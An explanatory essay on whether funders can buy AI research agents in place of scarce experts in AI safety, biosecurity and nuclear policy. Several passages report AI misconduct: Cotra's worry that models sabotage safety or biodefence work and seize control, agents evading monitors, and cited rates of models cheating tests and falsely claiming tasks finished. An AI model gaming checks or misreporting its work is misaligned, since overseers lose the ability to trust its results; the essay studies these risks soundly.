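# Can money spent on AI research assistants replace scarce experts in AI safety, biosecurity and nuclear policy?

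## Why money has not bought enough researchers

Catastrophic-risk research aims to prevent disasters that could kill a large share of humanity or leave civilisation unable to recover. Much of it happens in three fields. AI safety researchers try to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm, whether through the systems' own behaviour or misuse. People in biosecurity try to prevent and contain pandemics, including deliberately engineered ones. Nuclear policy specialists study how states acquire, control and might use nuclear weapons. Governments and companies pay for a good part of this work, and private foundations pay for much of the rest, often choosing questions that the other funders neglect.

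Some of those foundations have at times had money to give away but too few people they trusted to spend it well. AI systems can now do pieces of research by themselves, which has prompted a proposal that funders pay to run AI models where they cannot find staff. Whether that would help depends on what was in short supply.

### Short of people or short of money

A field has a talent constraint when more money would add little to its output because it lacks suitable people, and a funding constraint when suitable people or projects exist and need only money.

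If a foundation has $10 million to spend this year and receives only three credible applications, each for a $450,000 project, it can fund all three and have $8.65 million left. It faces a talent constraint, because twice the budget would fund the same three projects. It could double each grant, and the applicants might buy better equipment or hire an assistant, but there would still be only three people who knew what to do. With sixty credible applicants, the foundation would face a funding constraint. It could pay for 22 projects and would have to turn 38 away, so each additional $450,000 would fund another good project.

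In practice, a shortage of money is harder to tell apart from a shortage of researchers, because nobody outside a foundation knows how many of its applicants were credible. The Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers, a group of foundations that fund nuclear projects together, drew nearly 500 applications to its first open call. It funded 12 of them, for a total of $5.44 million, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026). That success rate of about one in forty could reflect a severe shortage of money, but the number of applications doesn't show whether the reviewers wanted to fund 200 of the rejected proposals or only five.

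### Why higher pay works slowly

Offering higher pay does draw more people into safety research, as textbook economics predicts, but several things slow this down.

The obvious reason is that training takes time. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, says in *AI safety technical research* that preparing for a technical job in the field can take up to several years, although exceptional people have moved from other quantitative subjects in less than one. The vast majority of those who lead research have a doctorate. Much of the effect of a pay rise announced today will therefore come years later, when the people it attracts have finished training. Until then, funders are mostly competing with each other, and with everyone else, for existing researchers.

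Funders have to compete with employers who can pay very well. Somebody who could lead mathematical research on AI could often earn $1 million a year or more in quantitative finance. At $1 million a year, $10 billion, an enormous sum in philanthropy, pays for 10,000 researcher-years, or 250 forty-year careers. A funder can't solve this by hiring two cheaper researchers in place of each expensive one, because two people who each have half the ability tend to produce less than one who has all of it. They have to coordinate, and neither may notice that they are working on the wrong question.

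Employers also struggle to know whom to hire. A degree and a good interview are weak evidence that someone will do original research well, and better evidence takes months to gather. Open Philanthropy, the foundation now called Coefficient Giving, once put about a dozen research candidates through trials of three to six months and hired five. It had billions of dollars behind it, so it can't have rejected the others to save on salaries. Grantmakers have the same difficulty, and they are further removed from the researchers. They read an applicant's earlier work and ask outside experts for an opinion, which favours people who already have a reputation and uses up the experts' time.

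Senior researchers' time may be the scarcest resource of all. New researchers need someone senior to suggest problems, catch mistakes and tell them when to give up. Each new hire takes hours from a person who already had too few, and money cannot duplicate that person. 80,000 Hours says jobs in AI safety are hard to get because there are too few managers. This shortage of supervisors also explains why a field can reject hundreds of eager and able beginners while its leaders complain that they can't find people.

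Many excellent researchers choose their work for the problem, the colleagues or the city, and offering them more than a comfortable salary persuades few of them to switch. Hiring the people who do switch for money is risky, because a funder can rarely verify a research direction and so relies partly on trust that the researcher wants to solve the underlying problem. If a biologist studying the immune system to stop pandemics finds that the work won't help, they will probably change course, but one who took the job for the pay may well carry on, and the funder may never find out.

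This argument is stronger for some skills than for others. Pay for very able people varies widely between disciplines, and a gifted historian or political scientist may be choosing between an insecure teaching job and leaving academia. A modest grant can redirect that person, and nuclear policy, which draws on those disciplines, might gain a good deal from such grants. Some research organisations also report that they would have hired more people with more money. Sceptics reply that those organisations recruit from a small pool that others spent years building. The argument therefore shows that money produces research slowly and that some of it is wasted, but not that money has stopped mattering. The amount wasted should depend on the kind of work.

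### What the researchers do all day

Most technical work in AI safety is done on a computer. A researcher might design a test of whether a model will deceive its user, write the code, run the test on several models and try to explain the results. Others work on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside an AI system and why it behaves as it does. Some build a small model with a bad trait to study how the trait arises. A smaller group proves theorems about properties that a safe system should have. 80,000 Hours distinguishes between contributors and research leads. Contributors carry out experiments and need to program very well. Research leads propose projects and set direction, and they need research taste, a sense of which questions are worth pursuing. Google DeepMind's safety team once offered a rough test for prospective engineers, which was whether they could reproduce a typical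 machine-learning paper in a few hundred hours, but there is no such test for research taste. Outside the technical teams, people in AI governance write policy proposals, advise officials and campaign.

Biosecurity involves a wider mix of work. The tasks listed in 80,000 Hours' *Pandemic prevention and biosecurity* include building tools to trace an engineered pathogen to its source, designing cheaper respirators, and finding ways to disinfect public spaces with far-UVC, a band of ultraviolet light. Policy staff press governments to stockpile protective equipment or to look for new pathogens by sequencing the genetic material in sewage. The sewage project alone needs software to find warning signs in the data, engineers to develop the sequencers, modellers to decide where to take samples, and somebody to deal with each city's procurement rules. 80,000 Hours judges that biosecurity is shorter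 of founders and operations staff than AI safety is, because many of its good ideas are ready but nobody has yet built them at scale. Some of the work doesn't require biology. Jeff Kaufman, a programmer who had helped to give away $2 million, moved into the field after hearing in 2022 that it now had projects for people with that background. Like Kaufman's earlier work, it involved handling very large amounts of data efficiently. Kaufman thought the donations had been very useful but that the direct work would be more so.

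Work in nuclear policy is mostly reading, modelling, writing and talking, and the audience may be a few dozen officials. The consortium's grants are fairly representative. One pays for an estimate of China's nuclear programme from open sources, another for modelling the effects of nuclear war, and another for work on crisis channels between nuclear-armed rivals. The work also includes bringing people together. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, for example, worked with two partner institutions to convene former senior officials of both American parties in a task force on preventing the spread of nuclear weapons (NTI 2026). Inside government the work can be closer to auditing. 80,000 Hours' *Nuclear weapons safety and security* describes how, in 1981, two young Pentagon staffers compared the official guidance on nuclear targeting with the actual war plans and found that the plans called for far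 more destruction. They rewrote the guidance with the backing of the Secretary of Defense. One of them, Franklin Miller, reviewed the targeting again seven years later and concluded that the United States could halve the number of strategic weapons it thought it needed. Such jobs generally require a high-level security clearance.

### How large the fields are

Nobody keeps a census of any of these fields, and the available figures don't even measure the same thing.

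McAleese estimated in *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* that the equivalent of about 600 people worked full time on technical AI safety and 500 on governance, policy and other non-technical work. The estimates were what the post calls intuitive guesses, based on each organisation's staff page, LinkedIn and published output. Commenters found an organisation listed twice and questioned the low figures for the big AI companies. One noted that McAleese's estimates for past years had risen with each revision, and calculated that the current one might be too low by 50 to 100%. It is therefore safer to put the total at one to two thousand people. McAleese estimated that the technical side was growing by 21% a year, so the number will have risen since.

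Biosecurity has much more money, but most of it is not aimed at the worst pandemics. *Preventing catastrophic pandemics*, from 80,000 Hours, estimates that the United States will have spent about $27 billion on biodefence in 2026, up from $17 billion in 2019. It also cites an April 2024 estimate that the world spends $130 billion a year on preventing and limiting disease outbreaks. Philanthropy accounts for about $1 billion of that, and only some 4% of the philanthropic money, or about $40 million, goes to the priorities of people worried about the very worst pandemics. The 2024 estimate took no more than forty hours to produce. Its author thought the totals were probably right to within a factor of two or three, and less certain still if people disagree about what counts as biosecurity.

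Private funding for nuclear policy looks tiny by comparison. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *New Philanthropic Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* (2025) describes Carnegie as the field's largest private philanthropic funder and reports that it had awarded a little over $160 million since 1983, an average of about $4 million a year before adjusting for inflation. The consortium began with up to $10.2 million. The MacArthur Foundation, until then the largest funder, had announced in 2022 that it was leaving the field. These sums exclude what governments spend on their own analysts, so they are a poor guide to the total number of experts. 80,000 Hours' figure of several hundred people who contribute to decisions affecting the risk of nuclear war is a guess. Its *Where are all the nuclear experts?* says that the nuclear expert has all but disappeared since the Cold War. A field can evidently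 be short of both money and people, particularly when a long shortage of money has caused the shortage of people.

### What an AI research agent is

An AI research agent is an AI system that carries out research tasks over many steps, such as writing code, running experiments and reporting results, with little human help. It combines a language model, which produces text in response to text, with software that lets the model use a computer. The model receives a task and writes a command, the computer executes it, and the output goes back to the model, which writes the next command. This loop can run for hours, and a user can run many copies of the agent at the same time.

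By the end of 2026, such agents can do many of the things a junior colleague does at a computer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a model that researches topics online, analyses scientific data, plots the results, and installs and tests software, dealing with problems as they appear on the screen. The model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of ordinary computer use, taking roughly 40 minutes a task in OpenAI's simulations. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. The newsletter Latent Space reported at the model's launch in September that Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI called it the automated AI research intern he had wanted. An intern can usually carry out an assigned task but still depends on others to decide which tasks are worth doing.

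Customers pay for an AI agent by use rather than by salary. They are charged by the token, a fragment of text that averages somewhat less than an English word. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) gives the November price of Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's leading general model, as $8 per million tokens that the model reads and $40 per million that it writes, a fifth less than for the previous version. At those rates, a job in which the agent reads ten million tokens of papers, code and results and writes one million would cost $120, plus the cost of any computing the experiments need. Customers can pay double for output up to two and a half times as fast. Money spent on running a model in this way is inference spending, as opposed to the cost of training the model, and the research it buys is AI labour.

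At Fable's price, the foundation with three applicants and $8.65 million left over could buy about 216 billion tokens of written output, not counting the cost of input. It would not have to train people, wait for them to finish doctorates or persuade them to leave finance. Could it get the research that it has been unable to hire people to do? And would the answer be the same in AI safety, biosecurity and nuclear policy?

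## The argument for buying AI research labour

The argument that it could comes mainly from two people. Ajeya Cotra, who led technical AI safety grantmaking at Coefficient Giving in 2024, made it in an interview that 80,000 Hours recorded in October 2025 and published in February 2026. Marius Hobbhahn, of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, made a more concrete proposal in *There should be $100M grants to automate AI safety*. Neither of them lays the reasoning out in steps, but it comes to something like this:

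1. Funders have more money than they can turn into good research by hiring people, or soon will have.
2. AI research agents can do some of the tasks that those people would have done.
3. Funders can buy AI labour quickly and in large amounts, with nobody to train or persuade.
4. Checking an agent's work takes much less human time than doing the work.
5. The tasks that agents do well include some that reduce catastrophic risk.

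If all five premises hold, funders should spend a growing share of their money on AI labour and favour the projects where it achieves most.

The premise that money is plentiful is easy to support for AI safety. According to 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*, donors gave the field about $9 million in 2017. Coefficient Giving alone gave over $400 million in 2025 and planned to spend more than $1 billion in 2026. 80,000 Hours also cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff that Anthropic's staff and the OpenAI Foundation could account for $37–100 billion of giving a year once the two companies go public. Most of that may go to other causes. But a tenth of the lower figure, divided among the one to two thousand people who work on AI safety, would still be roughly $2–4 million a year each, which is probably more than salaries could absorb. Nuclear policy has no such surplus. A nuclear funder might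 still buy AI labour to save money, whereas an AI safety funder would buy it to make up for people it can't find.

Buying AI labour in bulk makes sense only if the extra spending keeps improving the results. Until recently, models that reasoned step by step gained little from working longer on a task than they had in training. In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, an essay published by the research organisation Forethought in November 2026, James Tillman argues that some newer models keep improving well past that point. A model that never used more than 100,000 tokens on a task in training might still give better answers with a million. He thinks the improvement probably continues longest in subjects where small steps forward are easy to recognise, such as mathematics and hacking. If so, a funder could spend $10,000 on having AI work on one hard mathematical question with some hope of a return,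 but might waste most of that sum on a question about deterrence.

### Paying for AI use instead of salaries

Cotra said that more than 80% of her foundation's grant money paid the salaries of people doing research, policy analysis, advocacy and similar work. In a few years AI systems might do this work better than most of those people. If so, most of the money should go on AI use, whether the foundation buys it from AI companies or rents chips to run models itself.

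Cotra's main reason is speed. She takes seriously the prospect of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over the work of improving AI and each generation quickly builds a better one. She thinks that, by default, it might take only about twelve months to get from automated AI research to systems vastly more capable than people. She would much prefer ten or twenty years, but if it takes one, a foundation won't have time to train new researchers. It could instead buy billions of dollars' worth of AI labour, provided that AI companies were still willing to sell their best models at a price it could afford. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all plan to use AI to help make later AI safe. A foundation could use AI for work that fewer customers will pay for, such as defence against pandemics.

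Cotra suggested that, for the time being, the foundation keep testing how much of its grantees' work AI can do, and separately track what it spends on AI for them. It already paid for subscriptions and usage credits for a large number of grantees. She also suggested moving grants towards work that is easier to automate. If AI turned out to be very good at mathematical research, which was still a guess in October 2025, the foundation might fund more mathematical kinds of safety work, because it could get much more of that work done.

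Any funder who follows that advice will probably favour AI safety over the other two fields. Cotra expects AI to be less useful the further a task is from machine-learning research and programming. Her friends who did safety research of that kind were already getting big speed-ups. AI was much worse at her own work, which she described as weird thinking, emails and decisions about grants. She attributed the difference to feedback. A developer can train a model on whether its code ran, which is hard to fake. A developer can also train a model to produce white papers that readers like, because readers can react within minutes. Training a model to manage thousands of people through a year-long plan is far harder, because nobody knows until much later whether the plan worked.

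Some delays would remain however much AI labour a funder bought. A hundred agents may reach the first insight into a deep theoretical problem sooner than one would, but if the solution takes four insights and each builds on the last, they still have to find them in order. Factories that make protective equipment take time to build. AI could help to design an agreement between the United States and China, but officials from both countries would probably still have to meet and decide that they wanted it. Cotra therefore thinks some people should specialise now in whatever AI will find hardest, and she gives stockpiles of protective equipment and vaccines as a prime example. Her advice seems compatible with moving grants towards work that is easy to automate, since those grants could pay for AI labour while scarce experts concentrate on work that AI can't do.

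A model might also do bad work on purpose. Cotra argued that this is a risk in biodefence as well as AI safety, because a model that might later want to threaten people with a bioweapon would have a reason to do biodefence work badly. Her interviewer, Rob Wiblin, had suggested that sabotage was mainly a problem for AI safety, since a hostile model would have an obvious reason to undermine research on controlling it. If Cotra is right, biosecurity funders can't leave the problem to AI safety researchers, and people in every field will need to check for deliberate faults as well as ordinary mistakes. She said that checking everything slows the work down, but checking too little could give a hostile system the chance to take over.

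### Grants that grow with their results

Hobbhahn wants funders to pay for safety work that can make good use of more than $100 million in computing and AI labour. A team with a promising automated process, or pipeline, would start with less, perhaps $5 million for a year, including $3 million for computing. The team and the funder would agree in advance on what counted as success. The default would be a graph of spending on the pipeline against some reasonable measure of safety.

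If the graph rose convincingly, the team would receive $14 million, including $10 million for the pipeline, and try to add perhaps four more points to the graph without much sign of diminishing returns. A $108 million grant could follow within a few months, with $100 million for the pipeline. Over the three grants, pipeline spending would grow 33-fold, while spending on staff and overheads would quadruple from $2 million to $8 million. The team would have to publish enough detail for others to benefit, and could later seek $1 billion if the returns held up.

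The case for this spending depends on how success is measured. One of Hobbhahn's examples is the number of distinct, seriously misaligned features that an automated search finds inside a model. A feature is an internal pattern that corresponds to some concept, and a human expert would have to agree that each one counted was alarming. A team might learn to raise this number without making anything safer, in which case Hobbhahn thinks the funder should probably stop. A commenter on the post also objected that, because $100 million is a substantial fraction of all the money for reducing catastrophic risk from AI, doing very well on the measure should mean solving a substantial fraction of the problem. It isn't obvious that finding many alarming features would do that.

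Hobbhahn is most confident about monitoring, in which one AI system watches another for harmful behaviour. To build a monitor, developers need many examples of bad behaviour, and software can produce these by planting artificial failures in records of real use or by staging tasks in which a model misbehaves. Hobbhahn thinks millions of good examples are possible. Researchers can also have some agents try to get past the monitor while others improve it, with each round producing a score. Almost every part of the problem involves improving a measurable score, so current coding agents may already be able to do much of it. Apollo is building a monitoring product, which gives Hobbhahn a commercial interest in this conclusion, but the reasons are still good and other researchers can test them.

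Hobbhahn also thinks automated auditing is promising. In this work, agents invent situations that might bring out dangerous behaviour in a model, and they can count how often they succeed. Hobbhahn considers Petri, an existing tool for this, a good start, but finds its situations too few and too unrealistic. Agents could also search a model's internal workings for harmful concepts.

Propensity evaluations, which test what a model tends to do rather than what it can do, are harder to scale. A team could combine a large library of realistic situations with a list of feared failures and create a test from every pairing. But someone would have to judge whether each test was realistic and measured the right thing, and neither judgement gives agents a simple score to improve.

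Conceptual research, which includes working out how an advanced system might go wrong and what would count as preventing it, is the most doubtful case. Hobbhahn calls automating it the holy grail. When he wrote the post, models were much worse at it than he expected from their programming ability. They seemed to produce just any answer instead of a good one. More training might fix that, but it would require a grader that understands the subject well enough to recognise a good idea. Progress in automating this research might also help companies make AI more capable in general. Hobbhahn would fund attempts anyway, though he expects many to fail early.

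Hobbhahn's earlier post, *We should try to automate AI safety work asap*, separates pipeline automation, in which AI carries out a process that people have designed, from research automation, in which it also comes up with the ideas. The $100 million grants would mostly pay for pipelines. Someone must first invent each pipeline and persuade a funder that it measures something real, so the scheme needs a few excellent researchers and time from already overstretched grantmakers before it can use much AI labour. It would let those researchers spend far more money without adding to their number. Hobbhahn's examples all come from AI safety. A biosecurity team could perhaps write a similar application for software that looks for new pathogens in sewage data, but it is hard to say what the graph would measure for work on crisis channels between nuclear-armed rivals.

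### Spending now or saving for better AI

If AI labour keeps getting better, a funder might do more good by investing the money and buying later. In *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?* (July 2026), Will MacAskill and Tom Davidson of Forethought argue that a donor who expects AI to transform the economy should expect extraordinary returns from investing, plausibly 10 to 100 times the original sum. Once AI systems can replace human workers, organisations will also be able to grow without the hiring that now holds them back. These two effects multiply, so if a donor's savings grew tenfold and each dollar spent on AI labour came to buy five times as much useful research, a dollar saved would buy 50 times as much as a dollar spent today. MacAskill and Davidson therefore favour spending most philanthropic money during the intelligence explosion. *How Philanthropy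 Might Help Us Reach Better Futures*, which MacAskill and Mia Taylor published at Forethought in October 2026, also discusses the value of buying AI labour in that period.

Manifund, which helps donors fund projects and so has an interest in their giving sooner, replied in August with *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*. According to Manifund, a draft by MacAskill suggested that a large donor might give away 5% of its current philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. Manifund proposes 30–50%. Its main objection is that most future donors already hold their wealth in AI companies. Someone who gives $1 billion this year might supply half of all funding. If they instead waited until the money grew to $10 billion, the other donors' money would have grown tenfold too, and the $10 billion might be only 1% of the total.

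That calculation treats a donor's impact as equal to its share of all giving. This is a fair approximation when donors compete for a fixed number of good people, because each new dollar mostly raises the same researchers' pay. If AI labour is abundant, the approximation is poor, because $10 billion would buy about the same amount of research whatever everyone else spent. Other people's money would still matter somewhat, since the best projects might already have funding and heavy demand could raise the price of computing. But the objection is strongest in the fields where AI is worst at replacing people.

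Manifund also points out that organisations need years to work out what to do and to earn trust, and that funders need time to see which of their grants worked. It worries that by the time AI can run a foundation by itself, people may already have lost control. A comment under the forum version of *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* quotes the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who objects that by the time the savings have grown, either humanity will have lost or it will be winning and funding will be abundant, and that in both cases the best opportunities will have gone.

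The savings could also shrink. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asked how likely the leading AI companies were to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter reported an estimate of 10% from Claude, but would have guessed higher. A commenter also suggested that such a crash might not matter much, because funding might be worth much less in that world. That would partly reassure a donor who cares only about AI risk, since a crash would probably slow AI progress. But if a donor were saving for biosecurity or nuclear policy, a fall in AI shares would shrink their savings without reducing those dangers.

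MacAskill's more basic worry about the case for waiting is that doing philanthropy well on a large scale may depend on learning from the real world one step at a time, which no amount of AI thinking would speed up. A funder that wants every big city to test its sewage for pathogens has to try a few cities, find out why some refuse, and change the offer. Researchers who want to know which crops could grow in a nuclear winter have to wait for plants to grow. An experiment on a small language model, by contrast, may be finished by the next morning. Waiting therefore makes most sense for research that future agents could do entirely on a computer. A donor who will eventually want city contracts, factories or harvests should pay for the early steps now.

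The two sides are closer than they appear from their figures of 5% and 50%. Manifund quotes MacAskill as saying that the best spending today is often whatever will let a donor give more, and more effectively, later. Hobbhahn's $5 million starting grant would be a good example, since most of its value lies in finding out whether $100 million would be well spent. Manifund agrees, and thinks that much ordinary giving has the same effect.

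### How much more a fixed staff can do

Some arithmetic shows why the premise about checking matters so much. Suppose a research programme can't hire anyone else, and that each hour of its staff's time used to produce one unit of output. The staff now hand a share of their work, s, to AI agents. For each hour of work that the agents replace, somebody spends v hours on checking and correction. A unit of output then takes (1 − s) hours of work that people still do themselves, plus s·v hours of checking, so the programme's output rises by a factor of

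1 / ((1 − s) + s·v)

The three programmes below are invented. Their numbers are illustrations, not estimates for AI safety, biosecurity or nuclear policy.

| Invented programme | Share of work handed to AI (s) | Checking hours per hour replaced (v) | Human hours per unit of output | Output, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly programming | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.28 | about 3.6 times |
| Half data analysis, half laboratory work | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.65 | about 1.5 times |
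| Mostly interviews and meetings | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.85 | about 1.2 times |

The formula doesn't include money, so a funder can raise output only by getting agents to do more of the work or by reducing the time people spend checking it. Once the agents are doing everything they can, spending another million dollars on AI use doesn't increase output.

The foundation with three $450,000 projects has $8.65 million left over. If those projects were mostly programming, AI labour would add the equivalent of 7.7 projects, worth about $3.5 million at the foundation's usual price. If they were mostly interviews and meetings, it would add about half a project, worth roughly $240,000. Even in the programming case, spending all the leftover money on agents for these three teams would make sense only if the foundation valued research at well above its usual price.

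Better checking also helps some programmes much more than others. If checking took no time, the programming team would produce 5 times its old output, rather than 3.6 times. If v rose from 0.1 to 0.3 because the agents' mistakes were hard to spot, the gain would fall to about 2.3 times. Even if checking took no time, the team that spends its days in interviews and meetings would produce only 1.4 times its old output, because people would still do 70% of the original work. When v is greater than 1, checking takes longer than doing the job by hand, so the team is better off without the agents.

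The same figures help assess Cotra's suggestion of moving grants towards work that is easier to automate. Relative to its old output, an hour of human time now produces about three times as much on the programming project as on the meetings project. That is a good reason to move a grant to the programming project if the two used to be equally valuable. But if an hour on the meetings project used to do four times as much good, the meetings project is still the better use of the grant.

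The formula leaves out at least two important things. It counts all human hours equally, although checking may fall on the senior researchers whose time was already scarcest. If a research lead already spent the whole week reviewing the work of four juniors, replacing the juniors with agents might save salaries without producing any more research. The formula also measures only the kind of output people were already paid to produce, so it misses any gain from agents doing useful work that nobody would have paid a person to do, such as repeating an experiment on fifty different models.

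### When extra AI labour stops helping

The calculation also assumes that a team keeps working in the same way, whereas one with very cheap AI labour would probably change its methods. It might run a hundred rough experiments where it used to think hard about ten. Economists have a standard equation for trade-offs like this:

Y = (aH^ρ + (1 − a)A^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Y is research output, H is human labour and A is AI labour. The number a, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of human labour, and ρ (rho), which is at most 1, sets how easily one kind of labour replaces the other. The elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − ρ). If it is 2 and human labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to AI labour, a team that minimises its costs will raise its ratio of AI labour to human labour by about 2%.

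Suppose a = 0.5 and ρ = −1, which gives an elasticity of 0.5. The equation then simplifies to Y = 2HA/(H + A). With one unit of each kind of labour, output is 1. If the staff stays the same and AI labour rises to 9 units, output is 18/10, or 1.8. With 99 units it is 1.98. Output gets closer to 2 as AI labour increases but never reaches it. Hiring twice as many people would raise that limit to 4.

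Other elasticities give very different results. In each row below, human labour stays at one unit and a = 0.5.

| Elasticity of substitution | Output with 10 times the AI labour | With 100 times | With unlimited AI labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | no limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | no limit |

When the elasticity is below 1, the scarcer input limits output however much of the other a funder buys. The table shows that how much this limit matters in practice depends on the elasticity. At 0.5, a funder gets most of the possible gain from the first tenfold increase in AI labour and should then stop. At 0.8, even a hundredfold increase would bring output to only a third of its ceiling. Advising a funder would therefore require a rough estimate of the elasticity, not just knowing whether it is above or below 1.

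### Evidence from AI companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used records from four AI companies to estimate the elasticity of substitution between cognitive labour, meaning the thinking that researchers do, and the computing they use for experiments. They wanted to know what would happen if AI systems took over the thinking while the supply of computing stayed the same. Progress might speed up dramatically if thinking can replace experiments, but otherwise the AI systems will spend their time waiting for experiments to run.

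Whitfill and Wu used 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. For each, they estimated the company's staff, wages, research computing and computing prices. They then looked at how the amount of computing per employee changed as computing became cheaper relative to wages. Their baseline estimate of this response was 2.58, which is large enough to suggest that companies could easily substitute computing and researchers for each other.

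Their alternative calculation gave −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but this one was statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra thinking is useless without more experiments. The two results differ because the researchers measured the second input differently. In the baseline, it was raw computing, which became far cheaper, and the companies bought much more of it per employee. In the alternative, it was the number of experiments that a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. Those models grew so quickly that the cost of one such experiment rose faster than wages did. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on computing, which suggests that they couldn't make do with more thought and fewer large experiments.

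Which version is right depends on whether researchers can learn what they need to know about big models from small experiments, and the data aren't enough to settle that. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of the computing used for training, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption holds the number of large experiments constant, so they acknowledge that the estimate based on those experiments could be badly wrong. The baseline estimate isn't secure either, since it fell from above 1 to 0.89 when they calculated computing prices another way.

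The result matters for MacAskill's argument for saving, which depends on an intelligence explosion. In Whitfill and Wu's model, an elasticity above 1 makes an explosion driven by software alone at least possible. With an elasticity below 1, it would happen only if each improvement in AI made the next one so much easier to find that human researchers could have set off an explosion without any AI help, which they think is fairly implausible. A donor who is saving for the explosion is therefore relying partly on an elasticity that Whitfill and Wu estimate at either 2.58 or about zero.

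For a funder deciding whether to buy AI labour for risk research, the more serious difficulty is that neither estimate compares AI labour with human labour. The model assumes that AI researchers can perfectly replace human ones, which is one of the things the funder needs to find out. The data also come mostly from years when AI did little research, at companies whose aim was better algorithms. AI safety researchers also need computing power, so they could face a similar bottleneck if their experiments require very large models. In biosecurity the bottleneck may be laboratory time, and in nuclear policy it may be the attention of a few dozen officials. Whitfill and Wu's data don't measure how far extra thinking could make up for a shortage of either.

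## Which research can be checked

The argument for buying AI labour depends on people being able to check an agent's work quickly, and it tends to favour AI safety. But how easy the work is to check varies within each field. Some of the most important work in AI safety is about as hard to check as anything in nuclear policy, and a computer can score some of the work in biosecurity and nuclear policy within seconds.

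### Why cheap checking matters twice

Some tasks are outcome-gradable, meaning a computer can score the result against a measure fixed in advance. One example is writing a program that must pass a set of tests. Developers can train a model on such a task without anyone reading its attempts. The model tries thousands of times, software scores each attempt, and training makes the model more likely to do whatever scored well. Models therefore tend to be good at these tasks before a funder spends anything.

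Cheap checking helps the funder because it makes bad output easy to throw away. Suppose an AI agent succeeds one time in ten and each attempt costs $100. If checking is free, a good result costs $1,000 on average. If an expert paid $1,000 a day has to spend a day checking each attempt, a good result costs $11,000 on average. It also takes ten days of the expert's time, which is a bigger problem in a field short of experts.

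The check also has to be reliable, especially for harder problems, where the agent succeeds less often. Suppose the check accepts every good result and 5% of the bad ones. If the agent succeeds in ten of 100 attempts, the funder keeps ten good results and four or five bad ones, so nearly a third of what it keeps is wrong. If the agent succeeds only once in 100 attempts, the funder keeps about five bad results and one good one.

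### Three grades of research

In an April 2025 essay, *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorted research by how people evaluate it. Alignment research is the part of AI safety that tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend.

Carlsmith grades work that improves a numerical score as the easiest to check. The standard example is reducing a language model's error in predicting internet text. Much of the work on making AI more capable has a score like this, and so does some safety work, such as reducing how often a model cheats or flatters its user. In 2026, Anthropic set AI agents, its automated alignment researchers, to work on safety problems and gave them a score of this kind to improve.

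A score can also improve for the wrong reason. An AI agent that has to make a model lie less often on a test could make the model better at recognising the test instead of more honest. This problem gets worse as people put more effort into raising the score. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites results from two AI companies showing that models already game their own tasks. On coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 lied about having finished in 29% of samples. Such behaviour is still fairly easy to catch, but a funder that pays for higher scores should expect some of the improvement to be fake.

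Ordinary empirical science is harder to evaluate. Biologists and physicists ask whether an experiment was well designed, what its result means and what to try next, and they can't answer those questions with a single number. Carlsmith still thinks people have a good record of judging this kind of work, because new experiments keep testing the old conclusions. A lot of alignment research is similar. Companies will also want to automate biology, for example to cure cancer, so they have a reason to work out how to evaluate AI's scientific work. Safety funders may benefit without paying for it.

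Conceptual research is the hardest grade to check, since people can judge it only by thinking and arguing about it. Carlsmith's examples are philosophy, futurism and certain kinds of political debate. In AI safety, this grade includes arguing that a particular system is safe. People have a fairly poor record in conceptual research, and their disagreements last a long time. AI may still turn out to be good at it. Carlsmith already thought in 2025 that the best models were better at philosophy than most smart undergraduates, and conceptual work doesn't have to wait for experiments. But a buyer will have trouble telling good work from bad.

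How easily research can be checked can also change over time. Some years ago, people could only argue about whether AI systems would deceive their developers. Researchers can now test parts of that question because models have become more capable.

On this scale, laboratory biology ranks the same as most experimental work in AI safety. Carlsmith notes that AI labour has one disadvantage at every grade. People usually have good evidence that a colleague was trying to get the research right, but they have less such evidence about an AI system. They therefore have to examine the AI's work more closely.

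### Mathematics, the clearest case

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 papers on 372 open mathematical problems, all produced by an unreleased model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that the model had tried about 4,000 problems. OpenAI said it had fully solved 63% of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27%. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Leech and colleagues put the cost of that very roughly at $100 to $1,000. If the failures cost as much as the successes, OpenAI spent about $1,100 to $10,800 for each problem on which it published something, much less than a year of a mathematician's time would cost.

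The release included a complete proof in Lean for 42% of the problems. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematics so that a computer can check every step. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) explains how any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can check their own results this way.

The papers without such proofs were less reliable. OpenAI withdrew three of them, none of which came with Lean code, within a day of releasing them. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI also had to repair 14 other proofs, though Leech and colleagues consider that normal for new mathematics.

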